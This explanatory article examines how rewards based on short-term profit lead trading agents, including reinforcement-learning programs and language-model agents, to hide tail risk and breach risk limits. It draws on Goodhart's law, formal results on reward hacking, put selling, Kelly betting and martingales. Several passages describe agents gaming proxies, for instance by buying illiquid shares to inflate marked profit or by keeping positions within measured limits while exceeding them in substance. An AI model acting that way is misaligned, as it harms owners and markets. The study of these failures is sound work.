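# Short-term profit rewards and hidden risk in trading agents

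## Trading agents, rewards and risk limits

A trader, whether a person or a computer program, can report a profit every day for a year and then lose more than the year's gains in one afternoon. The trader need not have lied. Each day's profit was real, but so was a risk that the daily figures never showed. This happens when the owner of the money wants lasting profit, earned within limits on how much the trader may put at risk, but rewards something else, usually recent profit. The problem is old in finance, where firms have long paid people by results, and it has come up again now that firms and private investors hand trading decisions to AI systems.

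### What counts as a trading agent

A trading agent, here, is anything that chooses trades to raise a score. It may be a program trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts over time towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In finance the reward typically reflects profit and loss, according to Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though designers can also include trading costs or penalties for risk.

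A language model such as Claude or GPT can also become a trading agent when a user connects it to a brokerage account and gives it instructions in ordinary English. Software around the model supplies prices and news, keeps a memory of earlier decisions and turns the model's answers into orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. One sample instruction in *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American broker Robinhood, is to buy $100 of a certain share every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. Nobody has to write a reward function for such an agent. Its score is whatever the instructions ask for, or whatever results the user feeds back to the model, and it can be quite vague. Developers also use reinforcement learning to adapt language models to trading, so these agents are not always distinct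 from trained programs.

The oldest kind of trading agent is a person who earns a bonus. The bonus is a share of the profit that the trader's positions earn over a period such as a year, and it serves as the reward. Some traders may recognize that a position is dangerous and hold back for reasons outside the pay formula, but others may not.

Language-model agents reached ordinary brokerage accounts in 2026. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood let technically minded customers connect their own agents in May, and at the end of September began offering ready-made ones, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By the company's count, customers had by then opened over 150,000 agent accounts, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is about 200 per account, so the count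 probably includes more than completed trades. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, the American head of Moomoo, another broker, estimates that agents could execute some 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. Professional investors are also trying agents, with more supervision. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a fund run by Poesis in which AI agents pick shares and decide when to buy and sell, while people set the limits and approve the trades. The founders have had their own money in the fund since August.

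### Profit, leverage and the sale of a put option

Profit and loss is the change in an account's value over some period, after costs and excluding the owner's deposits and withdrawals. To calculate it daily, firms mark positions to market, which means they value everything in the account at the day's market price, even if nothing has been sold. A share that cost $100 yesterday and closes at $98 today shows a $2 loss today. A daily profit reward requires marking to market, which records how far prices moved but not how far they could have moved.

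Leverage is the ratio of an account's total exposure to the owner's money. Someone who has $500,000, borrows $450,000 and buys $950,000 of shares has leverage of 1.9. If the shares fall by 10%, the loss is $95,000, which is 19% of the owner's money.

A trader can also take on leverage without borrowing by selling options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. The seller receives a small upfront payment, the premium, and in return must buy the share at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell. The put works like insurance against a fall in the share price, with the seller as the insurer.

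Here is a small example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. An agent runs an account holding $500,000 of its owner's money, and the owner withdraws any profit as it comes in. A certain share trades at $100. Each morning the agent sells puts on 10,000 of these shares, with a strike of $95, that expire at the close of the same day. The premium is 2 cents a share, or $200 in all. If S is the share's closing price, the day's result is:

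Profit = $200 − 10,000 × max($95 − S, 0)

As long as the share closes at $95 or above, the puts expire worthless and the agent keeps its $200. A year has about 250 trading days, so a calm year brings in $50,000, a 10% return with no losing days. Then one afternoon the share drops to $85 and stays there. The agent has to buy 10,000 shares at $95 each when they are worth $85. It loses $100,000, or $99,800 after the day's premium, which is almost twice what the account made in the year.

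Selling puts can still be reasonable. If a fall of that size comes once in 500 trading days on average, the premiums just cover the losses. If it comes less often, the seller makes money in the long run, as an insurer does. But 250 winning days look the same in both cases. A long winning run does not prove that there is hidden danger, either. The electronic trading firm Virtu Financial disclosed only one losing day in its first six years. Waqar (2026), in *AI bots promise profits while you sleep, but risks remain wide awake*, calls this record extraordinary but warns that we can learn little from it about the trading bots now on sale to the public.

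### How a reward becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning the agent acts in steps. At each step it observes a state (prices, cash, current positions), takes an action (buy, sell, hold), and receives a reward that depends on the action and on what the market does next. Its rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

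E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀ is the reward at the current step, R₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

Q-learning, which Halperin and colleagues call perhaps the most famous algorithm of this family, shows how the numbers steer the agent. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth in each state. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

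new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Suppose that α, the size of the correction, is 0.1, and that γ is 0, so that only today's reward counts. Each morning the agent can sell the puts or do nothing, and both estimates start at zero. After one calm day the estimate for selling is $20. After two it is $38, and within a couple of months it is close to $200. The estimate for doing nothing is still zero, so the agent keeps selling. On the day of the crash the estimate for selling drops from about $200 to about −$9,800, and the agent stops selling puts only after it has taken the loss.

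Engineers would normally prefer the agent to learn that lesson on historical data, where it loses no money, but the data must then contain a crash. The standard method also maximises expected reward and ignores the spread of outcomes around it, so even an agent with accurate estimates has no incentive to limit the loss on its worst day as long as the average is good enough. Halperin and colleagues consider this often inadequate for finance, especially when the reward is plain profit.

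### Three periods that are easy to confuse

People who complain about short-term rewards may mean any of three lengths of time. The reward window is the period whose results count towards one reward, which is a day in the put example. The planning period is how far ahead the agent weighs the consequences of its current actions. The evaluation period is the period of results the owner reviews before deciding whether to keep the agent, pay it more or shut it down.

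An agent with a short reward window can still plan far ahead if its discount factor, γ, is high enough. Suppose two programs each receive a reward every day. If γ is 0.9 per day, a loss thirty days away counts for about 4% of its size in today's decision. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 74%, so only the second program has much reason to avoid losses next month. Similarly, a human trader with a yearly bonus may plan for a whole career or only until the bonus arrives.

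The evaluation period can be out of step with both. Poesis expects to hold its shares for about three years, but the press reported its result for October, when it lost 0.3% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost nearly 1%. Hindustan Times describes a private investor, Colin Edsman, who has one Claude agent check his open positions before each day's close and another write a weekly performance report. For the put-selling account, such a report would show a gain of $1,000 fifty times in a row. The mismatch also discourages caution. A hedge, a position that gains when the rest of the portfolio loses, may not pay off until a crisis months later, so an owner who judges by the quarter will see only its cost.

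### Limits, and three ways to break them

In addition to the reward, most owners set risk limits, which are ceilings on how much the agent may hold, borrow or lose.

| Limit | What it caps | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Position size | The amount in one holding or one trade | No more than $100,000 in one company's shares |
| Leverage | Total exposure divided by the owner's money | No more than 2 |
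| Stop-loss | The loss on a position before the agent must close it | Sell if the position is down 5% |
| Drawdown | The fall from the account's highest value so far | Stop trading at 10% below the peak |
| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss that results will not exceed with a stated probability | A one-day loss of no more than $15,000, with 99% probability |

Private investors mostly get the simpler kinds of risk limit. Coinbase lets users cap the agent's capital and the size of its trades and choose which assets it may trade, according to Finder, a comparison site that reviewed the disclosures of five platforms. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and, according to its *Put institutional power to work*, asks the customer to approve each trade unless they switch approvals off. None of the caps in Finder's comparison applies to how much a position could lose in a sharp fall.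 A separate account comes closest because it should confine losses to the money inside it, but Robinhood warns that losses on certain complex options strategies may exceed the original investment. All five platforms leave the risk of the agent's decisions with the customer.

An agent can breach a limit in more than one way, and how it does so affects what an owner can hope to detect. Suppose the owner of the put-selling account caps leverage at 2.

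An open breach is a position that exceeds a limit as the limit itself measures it, so anyone who runs the check will find it. For example, an owner might count puts at the full sum the agent might have to pay for the shares. If the agent sells puts on 11,000 shares, that sum is $1,045,000 and leverage is 2.09, which is over the limit.

A breach in substance is a position that stays within the limit as measured but carries more risk than the owner meant to allow. Suppose the owner counts puts at their market value instead. Puts on 50,000 shares are worth only $1,000 on the morning of the sale, so measured leverage is close to zero. But the agent has promised to buy $4.75 million of shares, 9.5 times the owner's money, and a fall to $85 would wipe out the account.

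A contingent breach is a position within its limits today that a plausible shock would push beyond them before anyone could reduce it. In the earlier example, counting the puts on 10,000 shares at the full $950,000 gives leverage of 1.9, which is a fair measure. If the share price drops to $85, the agent must take delivery of shares now worth $850,000, while the owner's money shrinks to about $400,000. Leverage rises above 2.1, so the fall in price has broken the limit even though the agent has done nothing since the morning.

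These three names are this text's own and are not standard terms in finance.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The owner of a trading agent wants lasting profit within stated limits on risk. This is the true objective, but the owner cannot observe lasting profit on the day of a trade, so they reward a measurable proxy, such as daily profit. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says roughly that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. Daily profit may be a decent sign of skill when neither pay nor training depends on it. Once either does, any strategy that produces daily profit is rewarded, including selling puts, which takes very little skill.

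Reward hacking means increasing a proxy in a way that fails to advance the true objective or harms it. It requires no bad intent, since the Q-learning program above only does arithmetic. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that poorly designed reward functions could lead AI agents to make decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets.

Whether the put seller is hacking its reward depends on what the owner wanted. An owner who meant to sell insurance, understood the odds and kept enough capital to cover the loss on the bad afternoon would have no complaint about any of the 250 trades. But if the owner wanted steady growth with leverage never above 2, they could reasonably object to all of the trades, including the profitable ones.

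## Three ways a profit reward leaves risk out

In a calm year, a yearly reward would have encouraged the put seller's strategy just as strongly as a daily one, although such agents' behavior is commonly explained by a horizon too short to take the bad afternoon into account. The put seller's options expired on the day it sold them, so any loss they caused fell inside the same one-day reward window as the premium. A yearly reward would simply have added up the premiums, which would have come to $50,000 in a calm year.

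"The horizon is too short" can refer to three different faults. In omission, the reward contains no term for risk, so a dollar of profit counts the same however much risk the agent took to earn it. In truncation, the reward window closes before the loss is booked. In under-sampling, the agent is trained or judged on data that contain too few rare losses. A longer window can fix truncation, but it doesn't fix omission, and it helps with under-sampling only if it brings in more data.

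### A crash that is missing from the data

Suppose an agent trades an account that starts every day with $500,000, because the owner withdraws gains and makes good losses. On an ordinary day it earns 0.05%, or $250, on average. Results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.2%, or $1,000, so about 40% of ordinary days lose a little money. On one day in 1,000, at random, the agent loses 60% of the account, or $300,000. Its average daily result is:

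0.999 × 0.05% − 0.001 × 60% ≈ −0.01%

That is a loss of about $50 a day, but a typical record doesn't show it. The probability of 250 trading days without a crash is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, and in such a year the agent makes around $62,500. If the safe rate is zero, its daily Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns) is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. Multiplying by the square root of 250 gives an annual ratio of nearly 4.

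For comparison, *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) considers hypothetical analysts who always know which companies will beat their industry rivals over the coming year. With American data from 1981 to 1999, a fund that spread its money equally over these analysts' picks would have had a Sharpe ratio of 4.26. The agent in the example has no foresight and loses money on average, yet in most years it would look almost as good.

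The agent misjudges the trade because it has to learn the odds from data, not because its reward covers only one day. An agent that knew the true odds would compare an expected −$50 for trading with zero for staying out, and would refuse to trade even if its discount factor were 0. The Q-learning program from the put example, trained on a calm year, would come to value trading at about $250 a day. If the year contained one crash, the average over its 250 days would be about −$950. A year of data therefore gives an estimate that is either much too high or much too low.

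Rewarding the agent once a year would not help, because the calm year would contain a single reward of $62,500 and still no crash. More years of data would help an agent equally with yearly or daily rewards, but 37% of four-year records still contain no crash.

Economists call this a peso problem. The Mexican government held the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar from 1954 until it devalued in 1976. Before the devaluation, investors who lent in pesos earned more interest than the steady exchange rate seemed to justify. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* describes the general case, in which people in the market expect a catastrophic change that happens not to occur in the sample. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices allowing for such a change can make a market look flawed when it is not. The investors in pesos knew about the danger, but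 the record misled statisticians who studied it later. An agent that learns to trade from such a record can be misled in the same way, and its trades put money at risk.

Goetzmann and colleagues suspect that peso problems may be everywhere in fund management where investors reward high Sharpe ratios. They cite a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, which in 1998 boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to a newspaper account, its manager promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks dropped by more than 30%. The fund appears to have relied partly on selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

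The fault is in the data, so developers can try to repair it. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) trains a portfolio agent on artificial crashes because real ones are scarce. A generative model produces the artificial crashes from patterns in past crises, including those of 2007–2009 and 2020–2021. The developer must decide how many crashes to add. If one training day in ten were a crash, the agent in the running example would learn that trading loses almost $30,000 a day, and would refuse many trades worth making.

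Importance sampling is a standard correction. *FIRE* (2022), which deals with server failures in computer networks, shows a learning program failures more often than they occur, then multiplies each result by its true probability divided by its probability in training. In the running example, a crash would get a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, and an ordinary day a weight of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. The weighted average returns to −$50. But the developer needs the true probability of a crash to calculate the weights. If the record contains no crashes, somebody has to estimate that probability from other markets, longer histories or judgement.

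There is still little evidence that better data make trading agents safer. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) compares hedging agents trained in different simulated markets. The agent trained on real market data had 3.1% smaller losses in the worst outcomes than a standard hedging rule, while an agent trained on artificial prices with constant volatility did not beat the rule. The difference is in the expected direction, but the study has only one test period, 2018 to 2023, and its confidence intervals include zero, so the gain may be due to chance.

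### A good bet with a ruinous stake

An agent can also know the exact odds and still ruin its owner. Suppose it can bet over many rounds on a coin that it knows will come up heads 60% of the time. In each round it can stake any fraction f of its wealth at even money, so it gains its stake if it wins and loses it otherwise.

Each round multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, so expected wealth is highest when f = 1, which means staking everything every time. After ten rounds expected wealth has grown about sixfold. But the agent still has money only if it won all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In that case it has 1,024 times its starting wealth, and this one outcome accounts for all of the expected wealth.

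Looking further ahead does not make an agent that maximizes expected wealth more careful. Ferguson shows this in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* by working backwards from the end of the game. In the last round, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth. In the round before, each dollar the agent carries forward will be worth $1.20 on average, so staking everything is again the best choice. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so the agent stakes everything each time, and a longer game makes ruin more likely.

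A longer horizon does help in some cases that look similar. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or a slower safe one. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80. Over 23 trips or more, though, the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing further. A longer horizon doesn't help the bettor in the same way, because the bettor's winnings compound, while the robot's rewards are the same size on every trip. However long the game lasts, the rare run of wins grows fast enough to outweigh all the ruined runs in the expected total.

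A concave objective solves the bettor's problem. This is one in which each extra dollar adds less to the score than the dollar before, so that large losses weigh more than equally large gains. The classic choice is the logarithm of wealth, which goes back in this setting to Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. If the agent stakes a fraction f, the expected change in log wealth per round is:

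G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

To find the highest value, set the slope to zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) − 0.4 / (1 − f) = 0

This gives 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), so f = 0.2, and the agent should stake 20% of its wealth in each round. For any even-money bet with a winning probability p above one half, the same steps give a stake of 2p − 1, known as the Kelly stake. After a typical ten rounds, with six wins and four losses, the agent has 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22 times its starting wealth. At a stake of 40%, expected wealth would grow by 8% a round, but G(f) is slightly negative, so wealth would almost certainly shrink over a long game.

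Kelly chose the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to the total. The logarithm also makes planning unnecessary. Ferguson proves that an agent which maximises expected log wealth one round at a time also maximises it for the end of the game. An agent with this objective can therefore bet sensibly even with the shortest possible horizon, while an agent that plans for the whole game can go broke if it has a different objective.

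Reinforcement learning programs behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, had a standard algorithm play a similar game, in which a fair coin added 50% to the stake or took away 40%. When they rewarded it with its winnings, its median wealth over 100 test runs fell from 100 to 0.00025 in 1,000 rounds. When they rewarded the change in log wealth instead, the median rose to 5,645. The program trained on winnings still had the higher mean wealth, about 48,000 over a million runs, compared with about 16,000 in the log-trained program's test runs. It had learned to increase its average winnings, as it was rewarded for doing, but almost every individual run did badly.

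People overbet too, even when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 students and young finance professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew had a 60% chance of heads. Participants were paid whatever they had at the end, up to $250, so neither missing data nor an early reward explains the overbetting. Even so, 28% went bust, 18 of the 61 staked everything on a single flip, and two thirds bet on tails at least once. Simulated players who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money reached the maximum about 95% of the time. The participants may have been bolder with $25 of someone else's money than they would be with their savings, but that hardly explains the bets on tails.

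Leaving risk out of the reward can also affect which version of a language-model trading agent an owner keeps. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compares an agent with and without feedback on its risk in 120 simulated markets. The agent with feedback earned 4.5 percentage points less on average, but its largest fall from a peak was 1.5 points smaller and the market simulator rejected fewer of its orders. An owner who looked only at profit would choose the agent without feedback.

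Log wealth need not be the right objective for every owner. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that people who value money differently should not follow Kelly's rule, however long they play. Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) take up this argument in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* and find that for most concave objectives, the best long-run choice depends on outcomes that almost never happen, such as an unusually long run of bad years. An owner who fears ruin more than Kelly's gambler does should stake less, but also relies more on estimates of rare events, which are the hardest to get from data.

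A concave objective also leaves out the owner's risk limits. For an even-money bet with a 95% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 90% of the agent's wealth. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly's approach but counts extremely large bets among its bad properties. The rule also depends on accurate odds. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) explains that when a bettor estimates the odds from past coin flips, the Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, equals the average past result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. After ten flips without a loss, the stake would be the bettor's entire wealth.

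A common approximation for the leverage that maximises long-run growth is average return divided by variance. In the running example, a calm year's data gives 0.0005 / 0.002² = 125, so an agent with a log objective would borrow as much as lenders allowed. Even at leverage of 2, the owner would lose 120% of their money in the crash.

Sometimes plain expected profit is the right goal. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Losses cannot shrink his future stakes, so he should maximise his expected profit on each bet. A large firm that gives many small, independent accounts a fixed sum each morning is in a similar position, as long as the accounts do not all crash on the same day.

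### Income now, losses later

Truncation occurs when the owner settles the reward after a trade has brought in money but before the trade's possible losses arrive. Suppose an agent sells 30-day puts on Monday and collects $6,000. If the owner rewards cash received, Monday's reward is $6,000, whatever happens to the puts afterwards. An agent that plans only as far as its next reward, or a trader who plans only as far as the next bonus, will ignore any later loss.

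Hedge funds are a well-studied example. Managers typically take a fifth of each year's profit as a bonus, and they keep it even if the fund later loses money, unless the contract lets investors claw bonuses back. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe such clauses as fairly unusual and show how a manager with no skill can exploit this bonus system. To earn 10% on a $100 fund, the manager sells 110 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 if a certain unlikely event happens. The options bring in $10, so the fund holds $110, exactly enough to pay all the buyers. The fund gains 10% if the event does not happen and loses everything if it does.

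At fair prices, the probability of the event is at most 1 in 11. The manager therefore has at least a 1/1.1¹⁰ chance, or about 39%, of repeating the strategy every year for ten years without the event occurring. If the fund then collapses, the manager keeps the bonuses from the good years. Foster and Young stress that the manager need not intend to deceive anyone. A person who sincerely believes they can outsmart the market may do the same thing, with the same result for investors. Delaying the bonus does not solve the problem, because so many unskilled managers would survive the delay. The problem then becomes under-sampling rather than truncation, since a decade of results may not contain the event.

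In liquid markets, marking to market removes most truncation without delay. On Monday the agent has $6,000 more in cash but owes puts worth $6,000, so its profit for the day is zero. As calm days pass, the puts lose value and the agent earns the premium bit by bit. Suppose the puts are worth $4,000 by day 12, when a drop in the share price raises the cost of buying them back to $40,000. The agent's reward for day 12 is −$36,000, although the puts have 18 days left.

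Let V₀ be the value of the account at the start and Vₜ its marked value at the end of day t. The reward for day t is Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, and the rewards over T days add up to V_T − V₀, the total profit or loss. Every loss therefore appears in some day's reward. If market prices reflect what may happen later, a loss starts to appear when the danger grows, before the money is due. Even an agent with a one-day horizon then has a reason to avoid a trade that is likely to end in a loss.

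Marking to market does not fix the other faults. The running example assumes correct prices every day, but its calm years still look excellent.

### When the marks are wrong

The cure also depends on whether the owner could actually sell at V. Private loans, property and many bonds may not trade on a given day, so someone has to estimate their value from a model or an appraisal. If the owner revalues a private loan only once a quarter, an agent can collect three months of interest as profit while the borrower gets closer to default.

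Stale prices cause similar delays in assets that trade only rarely. The last trade in a small company's shares may be a week old. If the market has fallen since, the account still shows the old value, and the loss may appear only after the reward window has closed. The results also look smoother than they should, which raises any score that penalises variation.

A trader who helps to value their own positions can put off a loss by choosing generous assumptions, and can do so without lying if the range of defensible values is wide. A program can get a similar result by trading. Suppose it holds a million shares of a small company, priced at $10 each, and buys another 20,000 just before the close, which pushes the price up to $10.20. The shares it already held are now worth $200,000 more on paper. A program rewarded for daily profit would learn to keep buying shares that it may never be able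 to sell at that price.

Even an accurate price may apply only to small trades. If 50,000 of these shares change hands each day and the agent can sell a fifth of that without moving the price much, it needs about 100 trading days to sell its position. Selling faster would bring in less than the marked value. This can make a risk limit ineffective, because the agent cannot reduce the position quickly when the owner tells it to.

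Simulations often hide the risk that a large order will move the price. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that tests on past prices commonly treat the agent as a price taker, a trader whose orders do not affect the price. Past data cannot show how the market would have reacted to a large order that nobody placed. An agent trained this way may therefore learn that it can sell a position of any size at the marked price.

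### Doubling up and rising leverage

Some strategies combine several of these faults. The best known is the martingale, in which a gambler makes a small bet, doubles the stake after each loss and stops at the first win. That win recovers all the earlier losses and adds a profit equal to the first stake.

Suppose an agent with $500,000 bets on a fair coin each day. It starts with a $250 stake and doubles it after each loss, stopping when it wins or has lost ten flips. It finishes $250 ahead on 1,023 days out of 1,024, on average. On the remaining day it loses all ten flips and $255,750, which leaves $244,250, too little for the next stake of $256,000. The average result is zero because the coin is fair. But without skill or options, the agent has produced almost the same record as the running example: a gain of 0.05% a day, a ruinous loss about once in 1,000 days, and a 78% chance of getting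 through a year without one.

A profit reward does not penalize the agent for risking $128,000 on the tenth flip to finish the day $250 ahead, which is an example of omission. The risk is also under-sampled, because most years of data do not contain a run of ten losses. If the doubling takes place over weeks and the owner counts a loss only when the agent closes the position, there is truncation too. A trader who keeps buying more of a falling share can then report each recovery as a profit and leave the losing positions open.

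Doubling up also pushes the agent toward its limits at the worst time, after a run of losses. If the owner caps any single bet at $100,000, the first nine stakes are within the limit and the tenth exceeds it. In a year of 250 days, the agent has about a 39% chance of reaching a tenth flip at least once. Several participants in Haghani and Dewey's experiment believed that some form of doubling up was the best way to play. The Kelly rule instead lowers the stake after a loss, so a player who starts with $25 and loses a $5 bet stakes $4 next.

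Leverage can also rise without any such system. A fall in the share price was enough to push the put seller's leverage above 2, and calm markets can have a similar effect when the agent aims for a steady profit. If the premium on the put seller's options drops from 2 cents to 1 cent, it has to sell puts on 20,000 shares instead of 10,000 to keep earning $200 a day. This doubles its loss in a crash, and takes its leverage from 1.9 to 3.8 if the owner counts the puts in full. According to Goetzmann and colleagues, the trading strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio also involves raising leverage after poor results.

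### From daily profit to a broken limit

The claim that an agent rewarded for daily profit will break its risk limits depends on several premises, any of which can be false.

1. The reward determines what the agent does. This is most plausible for a program trained on that reward alone. A human trader may hold back out of caution or concern for a career. A language model also follows its instructions and whatever it learned in earlier training, so a daily profit figure may have only a weak effect on it.

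2. The reward counts risk only once a loss appears. This is false if the designer uses a concave objective or deducts a charge for risk every day.

3. The agent has access to trades that usually make a little and occasionally lose a lot. An agent that may sell options, borrow or add to losing positions has many. One that can only buy widely traded shares with the owner's cash has far fewer, though it can still put too much into one company.

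4. Such a trade looks profitable in the results the agent learns from. Truncation and under-sampling can make a losing trade look good. The trade may also be profitable on average, and then omission is enough to make the agent take too much of it. The premise fails if the trade loses money on average and the agent's data reflect that.

5. The limits let the position grow until a plausible shock would break them. Software that blocks orders according to their loss in a severe fall could prevent this. A cap on today's measured exposure may not.

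6. The shock arrives before anyone reduces the position. In the running example the chance of a crash is 22% in one year and 92% in ten.

If the first five premises hold, the account has a contingent breach, even if it seems well within its limits. Suppose the owner in the running example tells the agent to stop trading once its total results fall below their peak by 10% of the account. Ordinary fluctuations would rarely take them more than 3% below the peak, so in most years the agent would never reach the limit. On the day of the crash, the account would go from near its peak to a 60% loss in one step, and the instruction to stop would take effect too late to prevent the loss.

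## When a proxy is safe to optimise

The put seller scores well on daily profit but serves its owner badly. The owner might look instead for a proxy that an agent could increase by any amount without doing harm. Almost no such proxies exist if the agent can follow any policy, but they can exist if the owner restricts which policies it can follow.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the proxy under a policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with:

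J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose an agent with $500,000 can hold cash, buy an index fund or sell puts. As in the earlier crash example, selling puts earns $250 on an ordinary day and loses $300,000 on a crash day, which happens one day in 1,000. The index fund earns $150 on an ordinary day and loses $50,000 on a crash day. Cash earns nothing. The proxy is profit over 250 days without a crash. For simplicity, the true objective is average yearly profit with crashes included. Adding a risk limit to it would only count further against selling puts.

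| Strategy | Crash-free profit (rank) | Average profit (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling puts | $62,500 (1) | −$12,500 (3) |
| Index fund | $37,500 (2) | $25,000 (1) |
| Cash | $0 (3) | $0 (2) |

Moving from the index fund to puts raises the proxy by $25,000 and lowers average profit by $37,500, so the proxy and average profit are a hackable pair. Moving from cash to the index fund raises both, so an agent that started in cash and improved step by step would look well behaved at first.

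A proxy that ranks the three options correctly can still be hackable, because the agent may choose between them at random. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points for the index fund, 5 for cash and 0 for selling puts, and each year the agent buys the index fund with a probability of 40% and otherwise sells puts. It averages 4 points, fewer than cash, but its average profit is 0.4 × $25,000 − 0.6 × $12,500 = $2,500, more than cash earns. Switching from this mixture to cash would raise the proxy and lower average profit, which makes the new pair hackable too.

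Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair is unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning one reward gives every policy the same score, or equivalent, meaning both rewards put all policies in the same order.

The example contains the main idea of the proof. A mixture follows the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. Both rewards rise steadily as that probability goes from 0 to 1, so any other policy matches some mixture on the proxy and some mixture, possibly a different one, on the true reward. Cash matches the 50% mixture on points and the 33% mixture on average profit. Every mixture between those two, such as 40%, scores below cash on points and above it on profit. An unhackable pair allows no such disagreement, so the two percentages must be equal for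 every policy, and both rewards must rank all policies alike. Policies that choose afresh at each step, instead of settling on a strategy at the start, need a more geometric argument, based on the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

But if the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. If the agent must pick one of the three strategies outright, the owner can give 10 points for the index fund and nothing for the others. This reward doesn't distinguish cash from puts, but it never ranks any two strategies in the wrong order. Alternatively, the owner can take puts off the list, and then even crash-free profit ranks the other two correctly. Ruling out only the policies with low proxy scores doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of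 all policies that come close to the highest score.

### How rewards go wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds, each with a counterpart in trading.

Misweighting means that the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the owner deducts a daily charge for crash risk. A fair charge is 0.1% of what a crash would cost, since the chance of a crash on any day is 0.1%. For the put seller this comes to $300, more than the $250 it earns. If the designer sets the charge at 0.02%, selling puts scores $190 a day and the index fund $140, so the agent sells puts. A charge of 0.05% would also be too low, but it would be harmless because the index fund would still come first, with $125 against $100.

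An ontological error is choosing the wrong measure for the right idea. For example, an owner who wants steady growth might reward the share of days that end in profit. The agent that doubled its stake after each loss would then score 99.9%.

A reward has a scope error when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a firm might score an agent on its share trades while another department pays the interest on the agent's borrowing. The agent would then gain by borrowing to buy anything it expected to rise, even by less than the interest. Truncation is a scope error in time. Under-sampling doesn't fit the scheme, because the reward may be right and only the data wrong.

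Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and blood glucose management. Five of them led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as the model got larger. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway fast and left the car's passengers stuck. An owner who had tested only the smaller models would have had little warning of this change.

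### Paying for the task that can be measured

A faulty reward also affects where a human trader puts their effort. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that employees with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can easily measure, as Wang and Huang (2026) recount in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Paying more for the measured tasks makes the shift larger, so a small bonus can serve the employer better than a large one.

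A small model with invented numbers shows why. A trader spends t hours a day finding trades and c hours checking what could go wrong. The owner values this work at √t + √c, so the first hours of each task matter most. The bonus depends only on the trades. The trader also cares about doing the job properly, and maximises √t + k√c, where k is 1 without a bonus and falls as the bonus grows. The trader's best split is c = k²t. Suppose a larger bonus also makes the trader work longer.

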